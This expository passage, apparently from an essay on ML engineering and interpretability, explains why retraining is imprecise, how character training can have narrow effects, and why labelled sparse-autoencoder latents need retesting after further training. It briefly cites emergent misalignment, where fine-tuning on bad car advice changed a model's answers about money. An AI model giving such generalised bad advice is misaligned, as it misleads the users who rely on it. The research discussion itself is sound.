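Retraining a model is also less precise than editing a constant in code. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model predicts ice cream sales from the temperature and the hours of sunshine, and the thermometer is faulty. The model will rely mostly on sunshine. If somebody repairs the thermometer and retrains the model, the weight for sunshine will change too, although nothing was wrong with the sunshine data. The paper discusses the inputs and settings of much simpler systems, but emergent misalignment is an extreme case of the same problem, since training on bad advice about cars changed a model's answers about money.

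Retraining can also change a model much less than developers wanted. Lindsey reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers therefore have to test whether retraining changed too much or too little.

Retraining can also make old labels wrong. A constant such as `deckSize` keeps its meaning until somebody edits the code that uses it, but training can adjust every weight that reads from a latent's direction. How often this happens is unclear. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from GPT-4o's original training texts, and its latents still worked after the model had learned to chat and then to give bad advice. At DeepMind, by contrast, an SAE for Gemma detected harmful requests better after further training on conversations. Anyone who keeps a list of labelled latents would have to retest the labels after each round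 of training.
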